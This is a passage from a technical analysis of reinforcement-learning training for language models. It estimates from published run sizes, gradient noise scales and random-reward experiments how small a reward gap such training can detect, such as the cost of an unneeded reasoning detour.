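A gap of 0.12 percentage points means one extra failure in about 820 answers. If half of the run's answers, or 2.66 million, had contained a detour that lowered accuracy by this much, that half would have had about 3,200 fewer correct answers than the other half. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1,150.

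The limits are somewhat too high, because they include differences in difficulty between questions, which GRPO's baseline removes. With evenly spread pass rates (a within-prompt variance of 1/6) and groups of 16, the strict limit for the whole run becomes

5.6 × √(1/6 × 16/15) / √5,324,800 ≈ 0.0010

or 0.10 points instead of 0.12.

The whole-run figures apply to a behaviour whose frequency and effect on reward stay about the same for all 10,400 steps. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length jumped. A detour that required the longer answers could lower reward only during the remaining 2,200 steps, or about 1.13 million episodes. The strict limit for those steps is 0.26 points.

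A gap near the limit could still change the model's behaviour a lot. DeepSeek penalised departures from a reference model with a coefficient of 0.001. With a fixed reference, this penalty would balance the push from a 0.12-point gap once a detour's log-odds had fallen by about 1.2, which would reduce its frequency from 50% of episodes to 23%. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the log-odds could fall by about another 1.2 after each of the 25 replacements. Whether they would fall that far depends on how fast training can change them.

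The number of different questions is less clear than the number of episodes. The run drew 32 questions 10,400 times, and *DeepSeek-R1* equates these 332,800 draws with 1.6 passes over the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. However, the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists 80,000 reasoning prompts (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic), with which the run would have made 4.2 passes. The supplement is also inconsistent about the coding prompts. Its table gives 17,000 in total, while its text describes 17,000 programming-contest questions plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems.

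The discrepancy affects only conclusions about questions outside the training set. Suppose the reward lost by taking the detour varies between questions with a standard deviation of ten points. The strict limit for new questions is then 0.12 points with 208,000 training questions and 0.14 with 80,000, compared with 0.10 for the training questions.

Multiple-choice questions make reward gaps harder to detect because the model can guess correctly. The 22,000 science questions each have four to eight options. If a detour makes the model lose the correct answer on one question in a hundred and it then guesses among four options, the pass rate falls by 0.75 percentage points instead of 1. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.8 times as many episodes.

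### Other reasoning runs

The largest documented run is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps with a batch size of 2,048. They once call this 2,048 prompts, but the number probably counts answers, because they compare it with batches of 512 and 768, and the batch of 768 consists of 16 answers to each of 48 prompts.

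The computing time supports reading the batch size of 2,048 as a count of answers rather than prompts. In the smaller runs, the first 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or 7 GPU-seconds per answer. The long run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 24 GPU-seconds per answer if each step had 2,048 answers, but only 1.5 if each step had 2,048 prompts with 16 answers each. Answers grew longer during training, which could explain a rise to 24 GPU-seconds but not a fall to 1.5. The run therefore had about 15.2 million episodes and a strict limit of 0.07 points. If the batch did count prompts, the total would be 242 million episodes and the limit 0.018 points.

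Khatri and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Compared with rewards of 1 and 0, this doubles both the reward gap and σ, so the detection limit in percentage points stays the same. They also stopped using a prompt once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. This saves computing time, but it also ends the comparisons that could detect a detour that does harm only on easy prompts.

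In the same study, Khatri and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, for 7,100 steps. Batches of 768 to 2,048 answers would give 5.5 to 14.5 million episodes. They also describe an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64. That comes to about 128,000 episodes if the batch size refers to answers, and several times more if it refers to prompts.

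DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had two RL stages. The description of the first gives the batch size (again 512) but not the number of steps. The second ran for 1,300 steps before preference rewards were added, or 665,600 episodes if the batch size did not change. Both stages included a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the target language. A habit that puts one word in a hundred into another language therefore lowers the reward for every answer by 0.01, and a run could detect that gap within about 150 steps of 512 episodes even if correctness stays the same.

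The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage of only 170 RL steps on 3,995 problems for the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It reports a "large batch size" and many answers per problem but gives no figures for either. The run would have needed about 31,300 answers per step to match the number of episodes in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. With 4,096 answers per step, it would have had about 696,000 answers in total, and the strict limit would have been 0.34 points.

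NVIDIA used a batch of 4,096 answers for a more recent model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 256 prompts per step with 16 answers each, in a stage that mixed 21 environments, meaning types of task with their own prompts and scoring. It doesn't report the number of steps in this stage. A secondary source, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), puts the total at 1.2 million episodes, which would be about 293 steps. The strict limit is 4.4 points for one step and 0.26 points for 1.2 million episodes. Training and generation ran in parallel, but the trainer assigned each batch in advance to a later step and discarded none, so steps times batch size should equal the number of answers generated.

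Some research runs are much smaller. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a study of how to choose prompts before the model has answered any, kept 8 mixed groups per update for 60 updates, or 3,840 answers in total. A run of this size can detect an average gap of 4.5 points across the mixed groups.

The table collects these figures, with limits in percentage points for σ = 0.5 and a behaviour that appears in half of all episodes.

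| Run | Answers per step | Steps | Total episodes | Strict limit | Lenient limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 (32 × 16) | 10,400 | 5,324,800 | 0.12 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage before preference rewards | 512 (32 × 16) | 1,300 | 665,600 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion model | 2,048 | 7,400 | 15,155,200 | 0.07 | 0.026 |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | 768 to 2,048 (assumed) | 7,100 | 5.5 to 14.5 million | 0.12 to 0.07 | 0.043 to 0.026 |
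| ProRL | at least 64 | about 2,000 | at least 128,000 | at most 0.78 | at most 0.28 |
| Qwen3, largest model | undisclosed | 170 | undisclosed | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 21 environments | 4,096 (256 × 16) | not given | 1.2 million (secondary source) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| *ThinkPrior* | 64 kept (8 × 8) | 60 | 3,840 kept | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Short runs can still improve a model a lot. The largest Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over a 170-step run. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a relatively short period of RLVR matched or beat a much longer period of supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) in every area tested. Neither result required detecting very small reward gaps. If checking a calculation raises the pass rate by ten points and half of the answers include a check, a run needs only 785 episodes to detect the benefit. A developer can therefore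 stop when the scores level off, long before the run has enough episodes to detect a gap of a hundredth of a point.

Training before RL also affects these limits, because it determines how often a behaviour appears when RL begins. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started RL directly from the pretrained model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two earlier stages for its reasoning version. In one, the model learns to imitate example solutions, and in the other, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If those stages make a detour rare, RL starts with few examples of it. At a frequency of 1%, the limits are five times those in the table.

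### One run or many

These limits assume a single shared tendency controls the behaviour on every kind of task. If Nemotron 3 Super instead learned about the detour separately in each of its 21 environments, and the 1.2 million episodes were split equally among them (about 57,000 each), the strict limit within one environment would be 1.2 points instead of 0.26.

According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA trained on all the environments together because training on one at a time severely reduced performance on other tests. This suggests that the environments affect many of the same parameters, so training on one kind of task can reduce or increase a detour on the others, but the data don't show by how much.

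*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each with its own GRPO run. A single final model then learns to imitate the experts on answers it generates itself, a method called on-policy distillation. If ten experts each receive a tenth of the episodes, the smallest reward gap each run can detect is about three times as large as for one combined run. The imitation stage provides no new evidence about reward, so if an expert has picked up a slightly harmful detour by chance, the final model learns to copy it along with the useful skills.

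A run may be able to detect an unnecessary detour from a small share of its prompts if the reward on them depends on length. Nemotron 3 Super learned to answer with less effort on 2% of its prompts at first and 1% later, and the reward on these prompts depended on the number of tokens as well as on correctness. A detour lowers this reward even when the answer is correct. If these prompts made up 1% to 2% of 1.2 million episodes, the run had 12,000 to 24,000 such episodes. For a reward with the same spread as right-or-wrong scoring, the strict limit on these prompts alone is 1.8 to 2.6 points. A token penalty can easily create a gap of that size, whereas a short detour may reduce correctness by far less.

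Counting every update as a full batch would inflate InstructGPT's total eightfold, and the error would be even larger for some reasoning runs. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* notes that a typical setup makes two to four updates on each batch of generated answers, but the run that trained the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 made 16. The same mistake would inflate its total 16-fold and make its detectable gap look four times too small.

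Several updates per batch can also reduce the evidence about rare behaviours. To keep training stable, PPO and GRPO use clipping, which ignores a token once its probability has moved too far since the model generated the batch. Wolfe recounts that MiniMax-M1's developers found this often happened to words such as "wait" and "aha", which were rare at first and mark moments when the model reconsiders. After the first update on a batch, these words stopped contributing to the remaining updates. If a detour begins with such a word and counts in only one of 16 updates, each on different answers, its effective sample is a sixteenth of the total and its detection limit is four times as high. MiniMax changed the method so that every token keeps contributing. DeepSeek instead set a very loose clipping threshold in the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1.

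We can't check these limits by comparing the final scores of two runs. Khatri and colleagues repeated one of their runs three times with the same settings and estimated the pass rate at which each would level off. The estimates varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, and the team treats differences below two points as noise. We therefore couldn't detect a gap of 0.1 points this way. Within a single run, the same model produces both behaviours on the same questions, so many of the differences between runs cancel out.

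### Agents

An agent often earns a single reward of 0 or 1 for an attempt with dozens of tool calls. In the software stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, for example, each attempt started a separate container with a copy of a code repository. The agent read files, ran commands and wrote a change, and a set of tests determined whether the attempt succeeded. NVIDIA ran this stage separately because the attempts took much longer to generate and needed more context. *Nemotron 3 Super* doesn't report the number of episodes in this stage.

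Generating episodes takes the largest share of training time even for ordinary reasoning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took from 70% to more than 90% of the time per step, in systems where the trainer waits for all answers to finish. In the paper's own smaller test, the share was 49% for fairly short answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning. Agents also have to reread a growing context and wait for tools, and a few very slow attempts can hold up the whole step. With the same amount of compute, an agent run therefore usually has fewer episodes and can detect only larger reward gaps.

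One agent run has published settings that look as large as those of a reasoning run. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, taught a research agent to use new tools for examining images. They list 3,000 rounds of generation with 32 prompts per round, 16 attempts per prompt and up to 100 turns per attempt:

3,000 × 32 × 16 = 1,536,000 episodes

The strict limit for 1.5 million attempts is 0.23 points. That total assumes the team ran all 3,000 configured rounds, but the paper does not state how many they ran before choosing the final model. Running all 3,000 seems unlikely. Before training, the agent made about 24 web searches per task on a visual search test, and at that rate 1.5 million attempts would require 37 million searches, on a cluster with eight GPUs. It would also mean 32 passes over the 3,000 training tasks. A single pass would take 94 rounds and give about 48,000 attempts,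 with a strict limit of 1.3 points and a lenient limit of 0.46.

Liu and colleagues also illustrate how hard it is for RL to reinforce a behaviour that the model rarely produces. Their agent had learned to search with text tools and kept relying on them after the team added image tools. It called the object-locating tool 0.37 times per task, while two general-purpose models called it 1.4 and 1.7 times. With the new tools but no further training, the agent solved 16.6% of the visual tasks. RL alone raised this to 21.6%, and training the agent to imitate corrected decisions before RL raised it to 28.8%. The team attributes the lower score from RL alone to limited exploration, which fits the sample-size formula, though the imitation stage also taught the agent new decisions directly.

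Long episodes do have one statistical advantage, which is that detecting a reward gap can take fewer of them. Suppose an agent takes a detour in 1% of its turns, independently each time, and every detour lowers the chance of success by the same amount. The variance in the number of detours is about 40 times as large in a 40-turn episode as in a single-turn one, so detecting the effect of one detour takes about a fortieth as many episodes. The total number of turns is the same, because each episode is 40 times as long. Long episodes lose this advantage if the detours always come together or if a later turn can undo their effect.

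*Nemotron 3 Super* describes a method called PivotRL, which trains on single turns taken from recordings of expert attempts. It picks turns where the model's next action is uncertain and rewards an action that resembles the expert's. Each comparison takes much less compute because the model doesn't have to complete the whole task. But the reward measures agreement with the expert instead of success. Reasoning with a detour earns the same reward as reasoning without one if both lead to the same action, however many turns the run includes.

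### Runs ten or a hundred times larger

The leading laboratories publish too little to calculate detection limits for their own runs. OpenAI introduced large-scale RL for reasoning with its o1 models but, as Khatri and colleagues point out, released no details of their training. They report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, but these comparisons don't include the number of episodes. These models were all released by 2025, so the largest runs today are probably bigger.

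The table shows what a larger run could detect if each answer took as much GPU time as in the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put that training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining. With 5.3 million episodes, that is about 68 GPU-seconds per answer. The limits are again in percentage points for σ = 0.5.

| Size of the RL run | Episodes | RL compute relative to pretraining | Strict limit | Lenient limit | Strict limit, behaviour in 1% of episodes |
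|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 3.75% | 0.12 | 0.043 | 0.61 |
| 10 times larger | 53 million | 37.5% | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| 27 times larger | 142 million | 100% | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 100 times larger | 532 million | 375% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

Each tenfold increase in episodes shrinks the smallest detectable gap by a factor of about 3.2. A run that used as much compute as the model's pretraining could detect a gap of 0.023 points. Detecting a gap of 0.01 points would take 785 million episodes and 5.5 times the compute of pretraining. If the behaviour appeared in only 1% of episodes, detecting the same gap would take nearly 20 billion episodes and about 140 times the compute of pretraining.

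Developers may use some of their extra computing power for a larger model, longer answers or agent tasks with many turns, rather than for more episodes. If a lab uses ten times as much computing power but each episode needs four times as much, the run has only 2.5 times as many episodes. The detection limit then falls by 37%, compared with 68% if the computing power per episode had stayed the same. Faster hardware and smaller models allow more episodes per GPU-hour. The 8-billion-parameter run of Khatri and colleagues used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on newer GPUs, and produced almost three times as many answers.

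## How much of a measured policy gradient is noise?

When a reasoning run updates its model on 512 episodes, about 98% of the squared length of the policy gradient is probably noise. This is a rough inference from one 30-billion-parameter model, though the few other measurements on language models also suggest a high share of noise. Such a run could still learn from small reward gaps, because the gradient covers every parameter and a single behaviour depends on only a small part of it.

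### The noise scale and the cosine model

The gradient from one episode equals the average gradient plus a random error. As with average returns, averaging B independent episodes divides the typical squared error by B. The noise scale, ν, compares error and gradient for a single episode:

ν = (variance of one episode's gradient, summed over all parameters) / (squared length of the average gradient)

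The noise in a measured policy gradient is as large as the gradient when the batch contains ν episodes. McCandlish and colleagues introduced this measure in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) to predict the largest useful batch size. Noise dominates the update when the batch is much smaller than ν, and extra episodes hardly improve the update once the batch is much larger.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use the noise scale to predict how closely a measured gradient points along the true one. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a batch of B episodes,

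expected cosine ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

In a space with many dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the measured gradient. If the true gradient has length 1, the error has length √(ν/B) and the measured gradient has length √(1 + ν/B). When c is 1, the cosine is therefore 1/√(1 + ν/B).

The factor c is the cosine between the average of many estimates and the true gradient. It falls below 1 if the method has a systematic error in direction, which more episodes cannot remove. PPO can have such an error when it replaces part of the actual return with its own network's predictions. GRPO has none if the trainer only subtracts the group average. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing by the group's standard deviation also causes no error in direction on any single prompt with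 right-or-wrong rewards. With graded rewards, the division can rotate the gradient. In the paper's counterexample, three equally likely answers earn 0, 1 and 3 points and the trainer samples them in pairs. The paper's numbers imply a c of about 0.98.

For a small step of fixed length, the expected gain in average reward is proportional to the cosine between the step and the ideal direction. An update with a cosine of 0.13 therefore has 13% of the expected gain of an equally long step in the ideal direction.

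### A sweep over batch sizes

Doubling the batch size multiplies a measured gradient's length by about 0.707 (1/√2) if the gradient is pure noise, but leaves the length unchanged if it is pure signal. Comparing the gradient's length at different batch sizes therefore indicates how much of it is noise, even if the true gradient is unknown.

Li and colleagues recorded gradient lengths for the same Qwen model. They trained it with GRPO on 64 to 4,096 prompts per update, with 8 answers per prompt, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the median length fell almost as fast as it would for pure noise, with a slope of −0.468 on logarithmic axes compared with −0.5. From 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, it fell more slowly, to 0.823 of its previous value.

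This last ratio gives an estimate of ν. The squared length of the measured gradient is proportional to 1 + ν/B, and the two batches contained 16,384 and 32,768 answers, so

(1 + ν/32,768) / (1 + ν/16,384) = 0.823²

The solution is a noise scale of about 30,000 episodes. With c = 1, a batch of 512 then has an expected cosine of

1/√(1 + 30,000/512) ≈ 0.13

The cosine between the measured gradient and the true one is about 0.13, which puts them about 83 degrees apart. Signal accounts for the square of this cosine, or 1.7% of the measured gradient's squared length, and noise accounts for the rest. The measured gradient is still much better aligned with the true one than a random direction, which among 30 billion parameters would typically have a cosine of about 0.000006.

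The estimate is rough. It uses median lengths where the formula uses average squared lengths, and the team measured only about four updates with 4,096 prompts. The slope over the smaller batches provides a partial check, since a noise scale of about 38,000 would produce a slope of −0.468. The estimate also counts the answers kept for training, not all those generated.

A second sweep by the same team shows how unreliable such inferences can be, because no single noise scale fits its results. The sweep used PPO with one answer per prompt on an internal Tencent model. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 reduced the gradient's length by only 9.5%, which implies a noise scale of about 1,200. But the slope over the smaller batches was −0.471, which implies a noise scale of about 13,500.

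The learning curves give some independent support for a noise scale in the tens of thousands in the GRPO runs. Runs with 128 to 1,024 prompts per update reached 77% accuracy on the AIME problems, or came within half a point of it, after about 123,000 answers. The runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts needed 1.6 times as many. In the model of McCandlish and colleagues, the number of answers needed is proportional to 1 + B/ν, where B is the number of answers per update and ν is the noise scale. If ν is 30,000, the two largest batches should need 1.5 and 2.0 times as many answers as the run with 128 prompts. The checkpoints were too far apart to test this prediction more precisely.

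The noise scale also explains why training with smaller batches made just as much progress per answer. When the batch size is far below ν, the cosine grows with the square root of the batch size. The team raised the learning rate in the same proportion, so progress per update was proportional to the batch size and progress per answer stayed constant.

### Other evidence from language models

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training and report that it was 60 to 2,000 times larger than the batches in their optimizer steps. Under the cosine model with c = 1, these ratios give a single step an expected cosine between 0.02 and 0.13. The smallest batch contained 32 answers, so the noise scale must have reached at least 64,000 in some measurement, which is the same order of magnitude as the estimate from the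 larger model.

Yang and colleagues select training problems whose policy gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient on a small, trusted set of problems. To see how many answers this takes, they used a small Qwen model for mathematics to compute each similarity score twice, with fresh answers each time, and correlated the two sets of scores.

| Answers sampled per problem | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
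|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.49 |
| 512 | 0.79 |

If the errors in the two sets are independent, this correlation equals the share of the variation in scores that is real. With 128 answers per problem, about half of the variation between problems therefore came from chance. The correlations are between similarity scores, not gradients, so they don't give a noise scale. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, the table implies a correlation between 0.1 and 0.2 for groups of 16, so a typical GRPO group reveals little about the direction of one problem's gradient.

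Noisy scores can still be useful when there are many of them. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave random rewards to half of the training problems. Their method selected the quarter of the problems whose gradients best matched those of the trusted set. Problems with random rewards made up 18% of the first selection and 30% of the selection at step 100, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

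Supervised fine-tuning has much less noisy gradients than GRPO. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, compared the two on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and competition mathematics problems. In each layer they divided the squared length of the average gradient by the variance around it, a ratio that equals B/ν for a batch of B episodes. The ratio was much lower for GRPO throughout training. One reason is that an example solution tells the model which token to produce at every position, while GRPO provides a single reward for the whole answer. They also attribute the difference to GRPO's clipping and reweighting, which suppress or rescale parts of the gradient.

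The same experiment suggests that this noise can affect training. With AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer, GRPO steadily improved the model's accuracy. With Muon, an optimizer that gives all the main directions of a weight matrix's update the same size, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Fan and colleagues think this happened mainly because Muon makes noisy directions as large as the informative ones. They also suspect that Muon disturbs differences that pretraining had established between parts of the network, so noise may not be the only cause.

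### Longer episodes have noisier gradients

An answer's gradient is its advantage multiplied by a sum of terms, one for each token. Each term averages zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the number of steps. The single reward at the end multiplies every term, so randomness in the reward amplifies this noise.

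Some tokens add much more noise to the gradient than others, so the noise depends on more than an answer's length. *The Optimal Token Baseline* approximates a token's contribution by 1 − 2p + s, where p is the probability of the chosen token and s is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. If there are two equally likely tokens, the contribution is 0.5. If the model chooses a token with 99% probability over a single alternative with 1%, the contribution is 0.0002. A long answer in which the model is nearly certain of most tokens can therefore have a less noisy gradient than a shorter one with many uncertain choices. In the paper's experiments, using these contributions to compute a better baseline let groups of 4 answers perform as well as groups of 32 had before.

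Wei and colleagues measured how the noise scale depends on episode length, but only in simulated control tasks. They mainly asked when PPO's critic, the network that predicts the baseline, is worth using. They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In the control tasks, a small network either swung up a pendulum or steered a running robot called HalfCheetah. Each episode had 5, 25 or 200 actions and one reward at the end.

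The networks were small enough for the team to estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes and compare it with the gradients from ordinary batches. They estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 episodes and used the cosine model to predict the cosines for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. The largest error was 0.047, for pendulum batches of 16 episodes. The table gives the noise scales for GRPO, in episodes.

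| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

Wei and colleagues prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and each action's contribution has a fixed limit, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. The noise scale has a similar bound if the true gradient doesn't shrink. When episodes had 40 times as many actions, the noise scale was 41 times as large for the pendulum and 28 times for HalfCheetah. Most of the increase came between 5 and 25 actions. After that, a larger true gradient offset much of the additional variance. The pendulum figures come from policies trained with different batch sizes, so that comparison does not isolate episode length.

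A baseline affects the noise even more than length does. For the untrained pendulum policy with five actions, the noise scale was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with GRPO's group average as the baseline.

The critic reduces noise but adds a systematic error. In HalfCheetah, PPO's gradient had a lower c than GRPO's in every comparison after the first 500 updates, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90. PPO therefore did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. With longer episodes, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and at 65,536 when they had 200.

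The language-model runs followed a similar pattern. In single-answer mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 episodes per update, and GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. With agents that ran commands in a terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points at 128 and 512 episodes, and the methods tied at 2,048. A larger noise scale for the agents would explain why the tie came at more episodes per update. But the two settings used different models, tasks and training procedures, and each agent configuration was trained only once. The team reports test scores for the language models, not noise scales. It measured some gradient cosines in mathematics, but only to check that its group size was close to the best.

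### Why a noise scale is not a detectable gap

For the one-parameter policy, the noise scale equals the lenient number of episodes, σ²/(q(1 − q)δ²). This no longer holds with many parameters, because the noise scale divides the total noise across all directions by the combined signal, while the chance of moving one behaviour the right way depends only on the signal and noise in that behaviour's direction.

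Suppose a model has 300 independent habits, each controlled by its own parameter and present in half of all episodes. One habit, checking the result, raises the pass rate by ten points, and the rest have no effect. With a return variance of 0.25, the noise scale for checking alone is 100 episodes. Each of the other 299 habits adds the same amount of noise and no signal, which raises the noise scale of the whole gradient to 30,000 episodes. The gradient measured from a batch of 512 episodes then has a cosine of 0.13 with the true gradient, as in the estimate for the Qwen model. But the expected update to the checking parameter is 2.3 times the standard deviation of its noise, so a single update makes checking more common 99% of the time.

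If one of the 299 habits is a detour that lowers the pass rate by 0.1 percentage points, the noise scale of the whole gradient hardly changes, but meeting the lenient criterion for the detour takes a million episodes. A noise scale of 30,000 is therefore compatible both with a gap that one batch can detect and with a gap that most published runs would not detect.

Pooling many updates reduces the noise in every direction. The table assumes updates of 512 episodes and a true gradient that stays the same throughout.

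| Updates | Episodes | Expected cosine of the pooled gradient | Checking moves the right way | Detour moves the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.13 | 99% | 51% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 0.38 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 | 51,200 | 0.79 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 512,000 | 0.97 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 5,120,000 | 0.997 | over 99.9% | 99% |

After 1,000 updates the pooled gradient is almost all signal, but the detour still becomes more common in about a quarter of runs because its share of that signal is so small that the remaining noise can outweigh it. The last row describes a run about the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

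The true gradient changes during a real run. Once the model checks its results nearly every time, the part of the gradient that reinforces checking shrinks and the noise scale rises. Wei and colleagues saw the noise scale rise sharply in pendulum runs that had stopped improving. But the number of episodes needed to detect the detour would stay the same, provided the detour remained equally common and the return variance did not change. Longer episodes can likewise raise the noise scale without making a particular gap harder to detect, because they add noise mostly in other directions. In a real network these directions partly overlap, so the gradient for one behaviour can also contain noise from other behaviours that share its parameters.

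*Two Clocks* provides indirect evidence that small pushes add up over many noisy steps. It studied when training collapsed without clipping, in 21 runs that varied the batch size and the learning rate. Halving the learning rate should quadruple the number of episodes before collapse if random movement causes it, and double the number if steady movement along the average gradient does. The fitted increase was about 1.6-fold, much closer to the prediction for steady movement. The expected cosine of each step was at most 0.13, but over dozens or hundreds of steps the consistent part of the movement apparently mattered more than the noise.

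## What happens when the reward gap is removed or weakened on purpose?

Language models can change a lot during RL even when the reward contains no information, so a change in behaviour alone is not evidence of a reward gap. Several teams have removed the gap with random rewards or weakened it with faulty checkers. Their results mostly fit the sample-size formula where the gap is large, but none of the experiments described here tests gaps near the detection limit.

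### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems but gave every answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so every reward gap was exactly zero. Each round of generation produced 16 answers to each of 64 problems. If each of the 300 training steps was one round, the run used about 307,000 episodes.

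Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, after a period in which accuracy fluctuated. When the probability was zero, all advantages were zero and the model did not change.

The model changed most visibly in how often it used what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, which means writing Python in the answer without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of answers contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%, although the rewards did not favor code. Code reasoning can account for much of the gain, because simply making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use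 Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points.

Llama and OLMo models, however, improved little or not at all with random rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo version that often wrote code was less accurate when it did.

### Why accuracy rose anyway

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which in their runs stopped raising a token's probability once it had grown by 20% within a round. A token that starts at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 85% can never reach it, because 1.2 times 85% is more than 100%. Lucky rewards can therefore raise common tokens freely but rare ones only slightly, which favours whatever the model already does most.

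To test this, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping by removing it from the formula, enlarging the batch for each update, or generating fewer answers per round. The last two methods left only one update per round, so no token could reach the limit. None of the three gave a robust improvement, although some runs without clipping improved by chance. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, while the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

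Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction is too small to matter.

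The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the larger part averages zero, so its sum over n independent answers grows only as √n, while the sum of a correction that always points the same way grows as n. A correction 17 times smaller therefore matches the larger part after about 300 answers, and even one 500 times smaller does so within 307,000. Clipping did have a consistent effect in the runs of Chen and colleagues, whose model gave less varied answers with clipping and more varied ones without it.

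Contaminated benchmarks are another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and a Llama model did so for 3.8%. If a model has already seen the problems, any training that makes it more confident may bring out memorised solutions. On a clean benchmark, only rewards for correct answers gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues found that most of the gains from faulty rewards disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models' training data.

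The comparison with the untrained model can also be misleading. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat few-shot prompting, which shows the model a few solved examples and requires no training.

But contamination cannot explain all the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and trained two saved versions of an OLMo model on them, one from the end of pretraining and one that had also trained on 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

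| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned from them | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The gains varied widely between runs. When the later version learned from the earlier one's answers, the best run gained 66.5 points. Since the average across all 16 runs was 4.5, the other 15 gained an average of only about 0.4 points. When the later version learned from its own kind of answers, the gain was more widespread, and the 15 runs other than the best averaged about 12 points.

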